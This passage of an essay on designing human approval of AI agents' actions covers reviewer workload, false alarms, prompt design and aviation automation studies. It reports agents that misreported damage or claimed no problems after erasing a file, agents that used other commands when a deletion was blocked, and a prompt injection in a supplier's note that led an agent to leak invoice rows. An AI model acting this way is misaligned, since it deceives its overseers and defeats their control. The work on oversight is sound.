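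An approver who gets 20 requests a shift, or one every 24 minutes, will probably find something else to do in between. The greater danger is then that each request will interrupt her while she is thinking about something unrelated, rather than that she will fall asleep. Looking after some of the servers herself between requests would help her keep track of the system's state and maintain the skills that Bainbridge expected supervisors to lose. Filling the gaps with more requests for trivial actions would raise her occupancy without either benefit. It also wouldn't solve the problem that people often miss errors they rarely see.

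### Measuring the workload a person feels

Once somebody is doing the job, even in a simulation, the company can test its estimate. The easiest way is to ask reviewers how demanding the work is. On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, people rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. Researchers average the six ratings or weight them by how much each contributed to the load.

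The separate ratings are often more useful than the average because they suggest different remedies. High time pressure suggests too many requests, while high frustration may mean that many of them seem pointless. *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making*, by IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, reports an experiment at Delft in which more frequent interventions by the automation raised frustration and lowered acceptance.

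Ratings also depend on memory and on what people have just been doing. In one simulation of manual air traffic control, ratings of equally demanding periods seemed to vary with how demanding the previous period had been. An approver may similarly rate an average afternoon as easy because the morning was very demanding.

Felt workload can also stay the same while performance changes. In Hancock's (2013) *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, 12 pilots steered a simulated aircraft, watched a set of lights and gauges, and dealt with ground targets. They handled the targets manually, with partial automation or with full automation. Partial automation closely resembled management by consent, because the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. With full automation, the pilots only had to keep track of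 what the computer did.

The pilots responded to the lights and gauges in an average of 3.28 seconds with partial automation and 3.81 seconds with full automation, so keeping the final decision didn't slow them down on this other task. But their workload ratings didn't differ significantly between any of the conditions. Hancock suggests that the manual trials may have seemed no harder because they lasted four minutes, while the automated ones lasted six. According to the text, the pilots also steered more accurately with automation, but the printed averages show the opposite, so the response times are safer to use.

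Researchers can measure workload by giving people a simple secondary task, such as pressing a key when a light comes on, and telling them to do it only when the main task allows. People who respond late or not at all probably have little attention to spare. An approval desk can use an existing minor duty, such as acknowledging routine messages, as the secondary task if neglecting it does no harm.

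The system's log already records response times to the requests themselves, but these are harder to interpret. An approver may answer in two seconds because the proposal was simple, because she knows the server well or because she didn't check. If she takes two minutes, she may have reviewed the request carefully, or taken a phone call and then reviewed it quickly. The log should therefore also record when she opened the request and when she looked at the evidence.

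Physiological measures, such as heart rate, brain activity and eye movements, can track changes during a task without relying on the person's opinion. However, *Mayday, Mayday!*, a 2025 paper on pilots, still treats it as an open question whether heart rate variability is a suitable indicator of workload. Pang and colleagues think that privacy concerns and regulation make routine real-time monitoring of controllers' bodies unlikely in the near future. Eye tracking is also limited because people can look at something without taking it in, as Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments*. An eye tracker could confirm that the approver looked at the folder's name, but not that she realised it held last year's invoices.

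These measures work best together and under increasing load. Pang and colleagues asked retired controllers to rate their workload from 1 to 7 in 25-minute simulations, then trained a model to predict the ratings from the traffic. The predictions were better when the model used measures of how close aircraft came to one another than when it relied on traffic density alone. The model also gave a range of likely ratings instead of a single value, which is a sensible way to present any workload forecast.

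### Controllers with automated help

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation where aircraft could choose their own routes. An automated aid helped them detect conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that would come too close together. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment, where the aid was imperfect, controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

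The aid therefore saved effort but became a liability when it failed. An approver might similarly save effort by relying on an agent's summary instead of opening the folder. A lower workload is good news only if somebody has also checked how she handles wrong proposals. The comparison is limited, though, because Metzger and Parasuraman's aid detected problems but did not propose actions.

Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013) studied a task closer to approval in *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*. They tested a tool that proposed a solution to a potential conflict as soon as a controller began to enter an instruction. Twelve certified controllers worked in pairs, one at the radar position and the other assisting. They had the tool at neither position, at the assistant's only, or at both. In each 50-minute run, traffic rose from about a third of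 the sector's alert level to one and a half times the alert level.

A keypad prompted the controllers to rate their workload every two minutes. The tool made no significant difference to the ratings, and it didn't change the time or distance that aircraft flew. There were fewer short-range conflict alerts when the tool was available, which suggests that the controllers were resolving conflicts earlier.

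The prompts also worked as a secondary task, since the controllers knew that separating aircraft came first. They missed 14.8% of the prompts overall. They missed more in the second half of each run, when traffic was heavy, and their replies became slower. Having the tool affected how fast they replied but not how many prompts they missed, so even two measures from the same keypad did not agree completely.

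All 12 controllers called the tool useful, but some said it was less useful when they were very busy. Most thought it showed too much information and took too many steps. It sometimes recommended an altitude that was wrong for the aircraft's direction of flight, and controllers then spent extra time choosing another. Handling a bad proposal can take longer than working without one, because the person has to judge it, reject it and still solve the problem.

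The controllers also felt they needed more training. Their workload ratings fell from the first test day to the second, and fell again on the third day in the busier half of the runs. A company that tests its approval desk only on the first day may therefore overestimate the lasting workload. Hah and colleagues expected the tool to eventually reduce workload below that of controllers without it, but their experiment was too short to confirm this.

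Other experiments have produced less favourable results. In one simulation with certified controllers, more traffic and more automation each increased workload and reduced situation awareness. More automation also led the assisting controller to look less at the radar and more at the decision tool. In another experiment, people did significantly worse on a secondary task when automation analysed information or made decisions.

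An agent's preparation therefore does not necessarily reduce the effort of a review. A trial like that of Hah and colleagues, which starts with few requests and ends above the expected peak, would show the request rate at which the actual approver starts to neglect minor duties or spend less time on each check. The trial should include some wrong proposals, because otherwise it would measure only how fast she can approve requests.

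### False alarms

Each approval request interrupts someone because something might be wrong. If 1% of proposed actions have a problem, 99 requests in 100 are false alarms. People who experience many false alarms tend to respond to later alarms more slowly or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. An approver who has just accepted 80 sound disk clean-ups has good reason to expect that the next one will be sound too, and less reason to open the folder before approving it.

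One possible solution is an automatic checker that flags suspicious proposals. If it flagged five of the six unsound proposals in a shift and 30 of the 594 sound ones, it would be right about 95% of proposals. But only five of its 35 flags, or one in seven, would be correct, just as most of the accurate approver's rejections were mistaken.

A meta-analysis of automated aids estimated, with a broad confidence interval, that an aid must be correct about 65% of the time to improve performance. A conflict-detection tool for air traffic control exceeded that threshold only when researchers counted the times it rightly issued no alert. Similarly, the checker at the desk scores 95% if those times are counted and one in seven if they are not, and the second figure is closer to what the approver experiences.

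Making the checker less sensitive would reduce the false flags but leave more errors unflagged. The company could instead keep the sensitive setting and use the flags to decide which requests the approver sees first, without presenting each flag as a warning. Either way, an unnecessary request takes 40 seconds of her time and some of her attention from the next request.

### When a request is worth making

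A simple calculation helps decide whether to ask about an action. If false rejections are ignored, a review pays when

probability of error × catch rate × loss > cost of the review.

Suppose that a review costs £1, including the delay, and that an error which gets through costs £500. If the approver catches 70% of errors, a review is worth its cost only when the probability of error exceeds 1 / (0.70 × 500), or 0.29%. If she catches only 13.6%, the threshold is 1.47%. At the desk, where 1% of proposals are unsound, reviewing a typical proposal prevents an average loss of £3.50 at the higher catch rate and 68p at the lower one, so the review is worth its cost only at the higher rate.

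False rejections raise the threshold. If she rejects 2% of sound proposals and each mistaken rejection costs £20, a review costs about 40p more, and the threshold at a 70% catch rate becomes about 0.40%. The threshold is lower when the potential loss is larger, so for an archive whose destruction would cost £100,000, a £1 review pays even if only one proposal in 70,000 is wrong.

The calculation is most useful when done separately for each type of action, because an average can hide large differences. Suppose that the 600 proposals consist of 300 disk clean-ups with an error rate of 0.1%, 200 server changes with 0.6% and 100 refunds with 4.5%. Together they contain six errors on average. At a catch rate of 70%, the threshold is 0.29%, which means asking about the server changes and refunds but not the clean-ups. At a catch rate of 13.6%, only the refunds exceed the higher threshold.

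The difficulty is that the choice of threshold changes the catch rate. A lower threshold produces more requests, which leave less time and attention for each. The approver then catches a smaller share of errors, and a lower catch rate makes each review less valuable, which raises the threshold again. The table below assumes that she catches 70% when she gets 300 requests or fewer, but only 13.6% when she gets all 600:

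| What the agents ask about | Requests | Occupancy | Errors caught per shift | Loss prevented, minus cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 600 | 83% | 0.8 | −£192 |
| Server changes and refunds | 300 | 42% | 4.0 | £1,695 |
| Refunds only | 100 | 14% | 3.2 | £1,475 |

Asking about half the actions catches almost five times as many errors as asking about all of them. These catch rates are invented, and the real ones may fall much less steeply. But the example shows why measuring the catch rate once and then applying the formula isn't enough. A company that measured 13.6% with 600 requests would conclude that it should ask only about refunds. After this change, it would find that the approver was catching 70% and that the server changes were worth reviewing after all.

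To find a workable threshold, the company can start with an estimated catch rate, work out which actions qualify for review and count the requests they would produce. It should then measure the catch rate at that volume and repeat the calculation with the measured rate until the rate it measures matches the rate it used.

Even then, the formula leaves out how each extra request affects the review of the others. If the catch rate in the example falls in a straight line between 300 and 600 requests, each additional clean-up request lowers the rate by about 0.19 percentage points. With 5.7 errors among the server changes and refunds, this adds roughly £5.40 to the expected loss, several times the £1 cost of reviewing the clean-up request.

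### A simulation of asking too often

Emre Turan, an independent researcher, simulated this problem in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026. Turan assembled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, deliberately including many difficult cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. A simulated guard allowed actions below a chosen score and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer.

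The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 actions and down to 20% by the 65th. Turan then varied the guard's threshold and counted the dangerous actions that went ahead, either because the guard had allowed them or because the reviewer had missed them:

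| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that go ahead when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, asking about everything let more danger through than asking about 64% to 72% of actions. When Turan minimised costs without including fatigue, the best policy was to ask about almost everything. The actions and the guard were the same, so the opposite recommendation came from the assumption about the reviewer.

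Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people, and describes the result as a direct consequence of the model. Reviewers in the model never took a break or recovered, and two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, compared with 1% at the operations desk. The percentages therefore don't show how often a real company should ask for human approval.

Even the definition of a dangerous action was uncertain. Turan labelled the actions, and three language models rated them for comparison, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following reviewer. The models agreed with each other only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The cautious reviewer rated 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. The majority rating matched Turan's label 74% of the time. Human reviewers might agree more or less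 than the models did.

In the formula, a harmless action near the start of the queue uses up some of the reviewer's capacity, so a dangerous one further back gets a less reliable check. This is why extra requests do harm in the simulation. Reviewing an action can't make that action riskier, because even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions. If the reviewer saw the most dangerous actions first, adding less dangerous ones at the end would do no harm in this model. A real desk can only partly do this, because it doesn't know in advance which proposals are wrong and some requests can't wait. But it can put the deletion of an archive ahead of 20 routine clean-ups, and schedule reviews that can wait for times when the approver is fresh.

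## Designing the approval request

The calculations so far assume that a review takes 40 seconds. How much the approver can check in that time depends on what the request shows her. She can start judging at once if it shows the action's effect and the evidence for it, but if it shows only a command, she first has to work out what the command will do.

Most approval prompts today are action-oriented. They show the agent's next step, such as a command to run or a file to send, for the person to approve. A consequence-oriented prompt shows what the action would change, alongside the person's original request.

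### Commands that don't reveal their effects

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub. There was confirmed harm in 158 cases, such as a wiped drive or the loss of documents with no backup. Another 49 reports demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused damage.

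Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt contained too little information for a sound decision. Some reports involved both problems. Zhong and colleagues think uninformative prompts are one reason users switch prompts off.

The 31 reports don't show how often uninformative prompts cause harm, because people seldom report approvals that went well and nobody counted how many prompts the users had answered. The reports are more useful as examples of what a prompt can leave out.

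One prompt asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. Approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, although the command looks like a routine installation. `cargo build` turns source code into a working program, but if the project includes a malicious component, it can also read the user's login key for other computers and change her settings. A long command, by contrast, can do less than it appears to. When a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file, the prompt showed a dense chain of instructions that checked for the file, changed one line and searched for the result.

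An agent's own description of an action is a poor substitute for knowing the action's effect. In reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the damage, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. One agent reported no problems just after erasing a file.

A more reliable method is to run the command where it can't do lasting damage and record what changes. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the disk that holds back every change until the user accepts it. The user reviews a list of the files the agent created, altered, renamed or deleted, rather than the commands it used. Agents that could see these lists noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the harmful changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still discard them. On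 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less.

These results don't establish how often a person reading the list would spot a bad change. YoloFS also can't undo the reading of a password, so it has to ask before allowing an agent access to sensitive files. It can't hold back a payment or an email either, so approval requests for those have to rely on a prediction of their effects.

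### Rewriting a poor request

Suppose an approver allows an agent to delete a folder of old logs from the order-processing server because the backup holds a copy. An hour later she receives another request: "Run `./sync-backup.sh orders-01` to refresh the backup. Approve or reject?"

Refreshing a backup sounds like a precaution. But this script makes the backup identical to the server, so it copies new files across and then deletes anything that the server no longer holds. It would erase the logs that she allowed the agent to delete only because they were safe in the backup. A better request would contain the following:

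| Part of the request | What the approver sees |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | "Free up space on orders-01 without losing anything we have to keep." |
| Exact action | Run `./sync-backup.sh orders-01`, which makes the backup identical to the server |
| Effect | Adds 212 new files to the backup and permanently deletes 1,460 old ones. These include last year's order logs, which an agent deleted from the server at 10:42. Neither place would then have a copy. |
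| Evidence | The list of files from a trial run at 11:05, and the record of the deletion at 10:42 |
| Unknown | Whether the company has to keep these logs, and whether a copy exists anywhere else |
| If she rejects it | The old logs stay in the backup. The 212 new files have no backup until someone copies them. |
| If nobody answers | Nothing runs. The request passes to the next approver at 18:00. |

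The rows from the instruction down to the unknowns follow design principles from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). They recommend quoting the instruction word for word, so that the approver compares the action with the instruction itself and not with her memory of it. If the instruction has since changed, the request should quote the latest version. They also recommend taking the details of the action from the system's own records instead of the agent's paraphrase, and having the system check again if those details change after the review.

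*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three studies at Microsoft Research, shows the value of direct evidence. In one study, 12 employees of a large technology company tried Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. One participant, who was ordering pizza and side dishes, read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket. She believed it, but the basket contained only two. A picture of the basket would have been better evidence than the log.

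Another task in that study shows why a request should list what is unknown. Participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed. A line such as "Child's price: not found, estimated" would have made the estimate hard to miss. Information the agent didn't find may also still exist. In the backup example, the agent has searched two places for the logs, and the approver may know of a third.

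A request that explains what happens if the reviewer refuses lets her compare two outcomes. Without that explanation, she might approve the backup script for fear of leaving the new files unprotected, not realizing that somebody only needs to copy 212 files without deleting anything. Her refusal should cover the effect as well as the command. Zhong and colleagues collected reports that include cases where software blocked an agent's usual way of deleting or reading a file and the agent used a different command to do it.

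The request needs to explain what happens if the approver doesn't respond, because the buttons don't show it. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes a simulation in which air traffic controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposed solution. An unanswered proposal lapsed in some runs (management by consent) and took effect in others (management by exception). The controllers had the same choices in both arrangements until the time ran out, which seldom happened. Westin found no difference between the two and analysed them together. The default matters more at a desk that is sometimes unattended, where requests are more likely to go unanswered.

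Approvers need feedback on their decisions as well as a well-designed screen. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. They changed the interface to address the tutors' complaints, and some of the changes helped, but the tutors still didn't know whether their corrections made any difference. An approver who rejects the backup script should later hear what happened to the logs, so that she can learn from the decision.

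### Testing four versions of a request

The backup script is dangerous only because of what an agent did earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative failure, in which an action that looks acceptable on its own completes something the user has forbidden. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent has permission to send files, and the file's name looks harmless.

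Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A monitor records what the agent does and which files it makes from which others. If the agent reads raw invoice rows while creating a file, the monitor lists those rows among the file's ancestors, even if the file contains only totals. The screen shows the user's instruction, the relevant history and the exact transfer, with a short statement just above the buttons that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records behind the statement. She has to decide for herself whether the transfer breaks the instruction, because the screen doesn't label it a violation.

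To test the design, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions (960 in total), six about sound requests and six about unsafe ones. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and some took the agent 12 steps.

The conventional screen briefly described the action. A second version gave the exact details, such as the file and recipient. A third added the user's instruction and a complete chronological log. The ledger held the same facts as the log but connected those that mattered to the decision.

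| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Correct answers about the request | Median time | NASA-TLX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

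The catch rate rose from 45% with the conventional screen to about 76% with the ledger. With the ledger, people also took twice as long, rated the work much more demanding, and rejected 14.2% of the sound requests, compared with 8.3% with the conventional screen.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional screen and the log, and by a further 8.3 points, from 39 of 120 decisions to 29, between the log and the ledger. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of organising the facts, and its result is uncertain. After adjusting for the type and length of task, the order of the trials, and differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 points. If their model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between a reduction of 19.7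 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval), so the ledger may be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals. The evidence that the ledger is faster is a little stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0.

The study was also exploratory, since the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious throughout. Someone who sees six unsafe requests in 600 may eventually read the ledger less closely than the volunteers did.

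The ledger did not reduce approvals of unsafe requests when the problem depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with the log and seven of 30 with the ledger. The groups were small, but a single statement may be too short to explain how a file came from a copy of an extract of a forbidden file. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for these cases.

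#### When the fuller request is worth its cost

If the approver at the operations desk took 33.2 seconds over each of 600 requests, she would be busy for 69% of the shift, compared with 34% at 16.3 seconds. The earlier figures were £500 for a missed error, £20 for a mistaken rejection and £1 for a 40-second review. At the rates in the study, she would catch 1.85 more of the six unsound proposals with the ledger, saving £925. She would also reject about 35 more of the 594 sound ones, costing £693, and the extra review time would cost about £254. These costs total £947, so the company would roughly break even.

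This estimate is rough because it treats median times as averages and uses rates from a study in which half the requests were unsafe. But it suggests keeping the full request for actions where an error is more likely or more expensive than average. If each missed error cost £5,000, the same improvement would save £9,250 and still cost £947.

#### Whether the statement is right

The volunteers saw correct statements about each action's effect. In practice the monitor has to work out those effects itself, so Hossain and colleagues tested it separately. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It flagged 95% of violations visible in a single action and 86% of cumulative ones. When parts of the record were missing, it flagged only 64% of the cumulative violations.

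The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking a person. Unsafe actions then went ahead in six of 120 runs with one agent, down from 52, and in seven with another, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Both agents used small language models and could take no more than 15 actions, so a more capable agent might find effects that the monitor doesn't track. Still, if software can block a clear violation, nobody needs to review it. Hossain and colleagues propose sending the approver the unknown cases instead, with a description of the missing evidence.

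### What a good summary can and can't do

The remaining studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* looked at how people check an agent's finished work. Agents usually provide a trace, which is a record of their steps, explanations and screenshots. Participants in the pizza and aquarium study found Magentic-UI's trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried shorter ways of presenting it.

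In the second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged answers using three displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the answer's requirements followed by the agent's assumptions. When the answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the checklist. These figures are only suggestive, because people also took longest with the checklist and each display came with different questions.

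Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, which a flowchart of the plan won't show. But participants also felt lost when a display didn't convey the process. They liked seeing the agent's assumptions and what it had looked for but not found. One participant said that the displays without this information had conveyed confidence where there was none.

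For the third study, the researchers attached the checklist to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant that this was unknown, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used the original display for four answers and the new one for the other four.

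People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the original. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display (77.1%) and 35 with the original (72.9%), which is no meaningful improvement. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting sound answers.

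However, people's average confidence in the wrong answers they had accepted did rise, from 3.6 on a seven-point scale with the original display to 4.8 with the new one. With so few people, the size of this effect is very uncertain, and the interval only just excludes zero. But an approver who is confidently wrong is less likely to look again or ask a colleague.

The ledger and the checklist both organised evidence that people could already see. They saved time, but neither clearly improved decisions. Faster reviews after adding summaries therefore don't show that approvers are catching more errors.

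The studies differ on confidence. In the ledger study, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual result, was 0.143 with the ledger and 0.164 with the log (lower is better).

The source of the summaries may explain the difference. The ledger's statements came from a record of what the agent had done, and in the experiment they were true. The researchers at Microsoft made their checklist by hand from the agent's reasoning. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick, so the agent's mistake looked like the result of a check. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two studies also used different people, tasks and comparisons. Hossain and colleagues say the necessary next step is to show people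 deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and measure how many they notice.

Until someone has done that, the safer design is a summary that states facts the approver can check and leaves her to judge the action. It should read "Deletes 1,460 files from the backup", which prompts her to open the list of files, rather than "Backup verified, safe to run", which gives her a reason not to. A tick should appear only where something other than the agent has done the checking.

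### Proposals that match the approver's own methods

An approver may also find a request easier to accept because it proposes what she would have done herself. Researchers call this strategic conformance, the match between a machine's apparent way of solving a problem and the operator's own. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reported an experiment on it with 16 professional air traffic controllers. This was the simulation with the 15-second limit, which Westin later described in detail.

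The controllers first resolved conflicts between aircraft by hand. A couple of weeks later, they worked with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its proposals were replays of each controller's own earlier solutions, and the rest were a colleague's different but workable solutions to the same conflicts. The researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the exit points, and the controllers reported that they had not recognised their own work.

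Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They responded to their own in 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.9 seconds for their colleagues'. Traffic complexity had an effect of similar size on acceptance, with controllers accepting 74.6% of proposals in complex traffic and 57.0% in simple traffic. Westin suggests this may be because they evaluated the proposals less fully under time pressure.

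Air traffic controllers rejected a quarter of the replays of their own solutions, 64 out of 256. To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn gave 14 Swedish controllers the same conflict four times in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Most controllers were consistent in some general respect, such as whether to send one aircraft behind or in front of the other. They varied more in the details, such as which aircraft to turn and in which direction. A controller shown a replay of their own solution might therefore have chosen a different one that day.

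The effect of conformance was weaker this time. Nine trainees accepted 77.8% of proposals that matched their own style and 66.7% of those that didn't, a difference of two proposals out of 18, which could easily be due to chance. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 out of 20 proposals of both kinds. Some questionnaire responses indicated that controllers had accepted proposals they disagreed with, so a 95% approval rate did not mean they thought 95% of the proposals were right.

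A later simulation with 34 controllers, reported in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* by Westin, Borst and colleagues, compared proposals based on each controller's own preferences, on the group's preferences, and on an optimisation that ignored both. How closely a proposal matched a controller's own preferences again affected acceptance. Controllers responded better to the optimised proposals when those proposals kept aircraft about as far apart as the controllers preferred.

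There is a good argument for making proposals familiar. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, point out that optimised routes can meet every formal requirement and still look erratic to a controller. Their agent, Mallard, chooses from a ranked list of tactics that controllers already use, links each instruction to the conflict it is meant to resolve, and simulates its effect before issuing it. So far, Mallard has had only preliminary reviews by controllers and tests in simplified scenarios. But a person who recognises the tactic can concentrate on whether it suits the situation. At the operations desk, the approver can more easily notice an unusual step if the agent clears disks in the order she would use.

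However, conformance may make people more likely to accept bad advice as well as good. Every proposal in the experiment with 16 controllers was workable, so the results show how often they rejected safe solutions but not how often they would catch unsafe ones. The controllers may have responded faster because familiar proposals were easier to check, or because they checked them less. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence trust and acceptance regardless of how reliable they are, and Westin and colleagues accept that conformance will sometimes reproduce human errors.

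Suppose the approver has always agreed to delete logs after 12 months. An agent that learns from her decisions will propose the same for a customer whose new contract requires the company to keep logs for 24 months. She is likely to approve the deletion and overlook the contract, because the agent has learned her own habit. An agent that had not learned it might have made a different proposal, which could have prompted her to check the contract.

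To settle this, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with some unsafe proposals, half of them in the controller's own style. If controllers accepted more of the unsafe proposals in that style, familiarity would be making them less careful. The result would also help evaluate Westin and colleagues' suggestion that a new system should start by imitating its operator and introduce different solutions as trust grows. Under that approach, the operator would come to trust the system because it agreed with her, which is weak evidence that it will be right when it disagrees.

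## Preventing automation surprise

An approver can read a clear request and agree with its goal, yet not foresee what the machine will do to reach it. Suppose an air traffic controller asks the crew of a Boeing 757 to land on a different runway. The pilot agrees and enters the new runway in the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the autopilot along it. The computer changes the runway but also deletes all its altitude limits for the descent.

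Olson's *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001) explains why the automation deletes the altitude limits for a descent when the pilot changes the runway. A change of runway often means landing from the opposite direction, so the designers assumed that the pilot would want to plan a new descent. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to keep to the limits. Pilots agree to the new runway without being asked about the altitudes. They often fail to notice the deletion and then miss an altitude that the controller assigned.

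### How a surprise develops

Olson takes the idea of automation surprise from a 1997 handbook chapter by Sarter, Woods and Billings. He describes it as a person's failure to track or anticipate what an automated system does, which leads to unintended behaviour. This wording places the failure in the person, although many of the causes he lists are in the machine's design.

An automation surprise starts with a gap in the person's mental model, her understanding of how the system works. For example, a pilot may never have learned that changing the runway deletes the altitude limits. Or she may have learned it in training but be unable to recall it in flight, which researchers call inert knowledge.

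A gap between what an operator expects and what the system does becomes dangerous when the system is in a mode she hasn't noticed, because the same input can have very different effects in different modes. In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to set an angle of descent. The autopilot was in a mode that treated their entry as a rate of descent, 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway.

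Good feedback could alert a pilot to a change in the automation's behaviour in time to respond. But a flight management computer holds far more information than its screen can show at once, so the pilot has to realise that she needs a particular item and remember which page it is on. Cockpit displays also tend to show what the automation is doing but not why. If she misses the feedback, she discovers the change through its effect, when she has less time to correct it and may not know the cause.

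Olson, drawing on a report in *Aviation Week*, describes the crash of an Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. The copilot accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which abandons a landing and climbs away. The pilots kept trying to land, using the elevators to push the nose down while the autopilot used the trim, a separate control, to raise it. They knew the aircraft was hard to control but couldn't work out that the autopilot was responsible. In go-around mode, the system locked out their nose-down trim commands, and pushing on the control column did not override the autopilot. The aircraft pitched up until nearly vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

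The Nagoya accident is evidence that an unnoticed mode can be dangerous. It doesn't show whether asking for consent would help, because nobody had asked the pilots to approve a climb.

### An experiment with 30 pilots

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots who had to agree to an action would notice a problem with it. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents in a simulator while responding to clearances (instructions and permissions from air traffic control). The clearances arrived by data link, as digital messages. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse the clearance or intervene. Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, had used a similar method, sending pilots unacceptable clearances and recording whether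 they noticed.

The researchers varied the time pressure and the display, which presented information as text or graphics. They also varied the type of conflict. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, define a goal conflict as one in which the clearance itself is wrong, either because it breaks another restriction or because it doesn't fit the aircraft's current state. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less than the pilot expects, more than she expects, or the right task in the wrong way. Each type has an equivalent at the operations desk:

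| Conflict | In the cockpit | At the operations desk |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance breaks another flight restriction or regulation | Delete logs that a customer's contract requires the company to keep |
| Impossible goal | The clearance is to descend to an altitude above the aircraft | Free up space by moving files to a disk that is already full |
| Does less than expected | The automation carries out only part of the clearance | The agent deletes the folder from one of two servers |
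| Does more than expected | The automation also deletes the altitude limits | The agent also empties a linked folder |
| Does it differently | The automation uses a method the pilot did not want | The agent frees up space by moving the logs to a public website |

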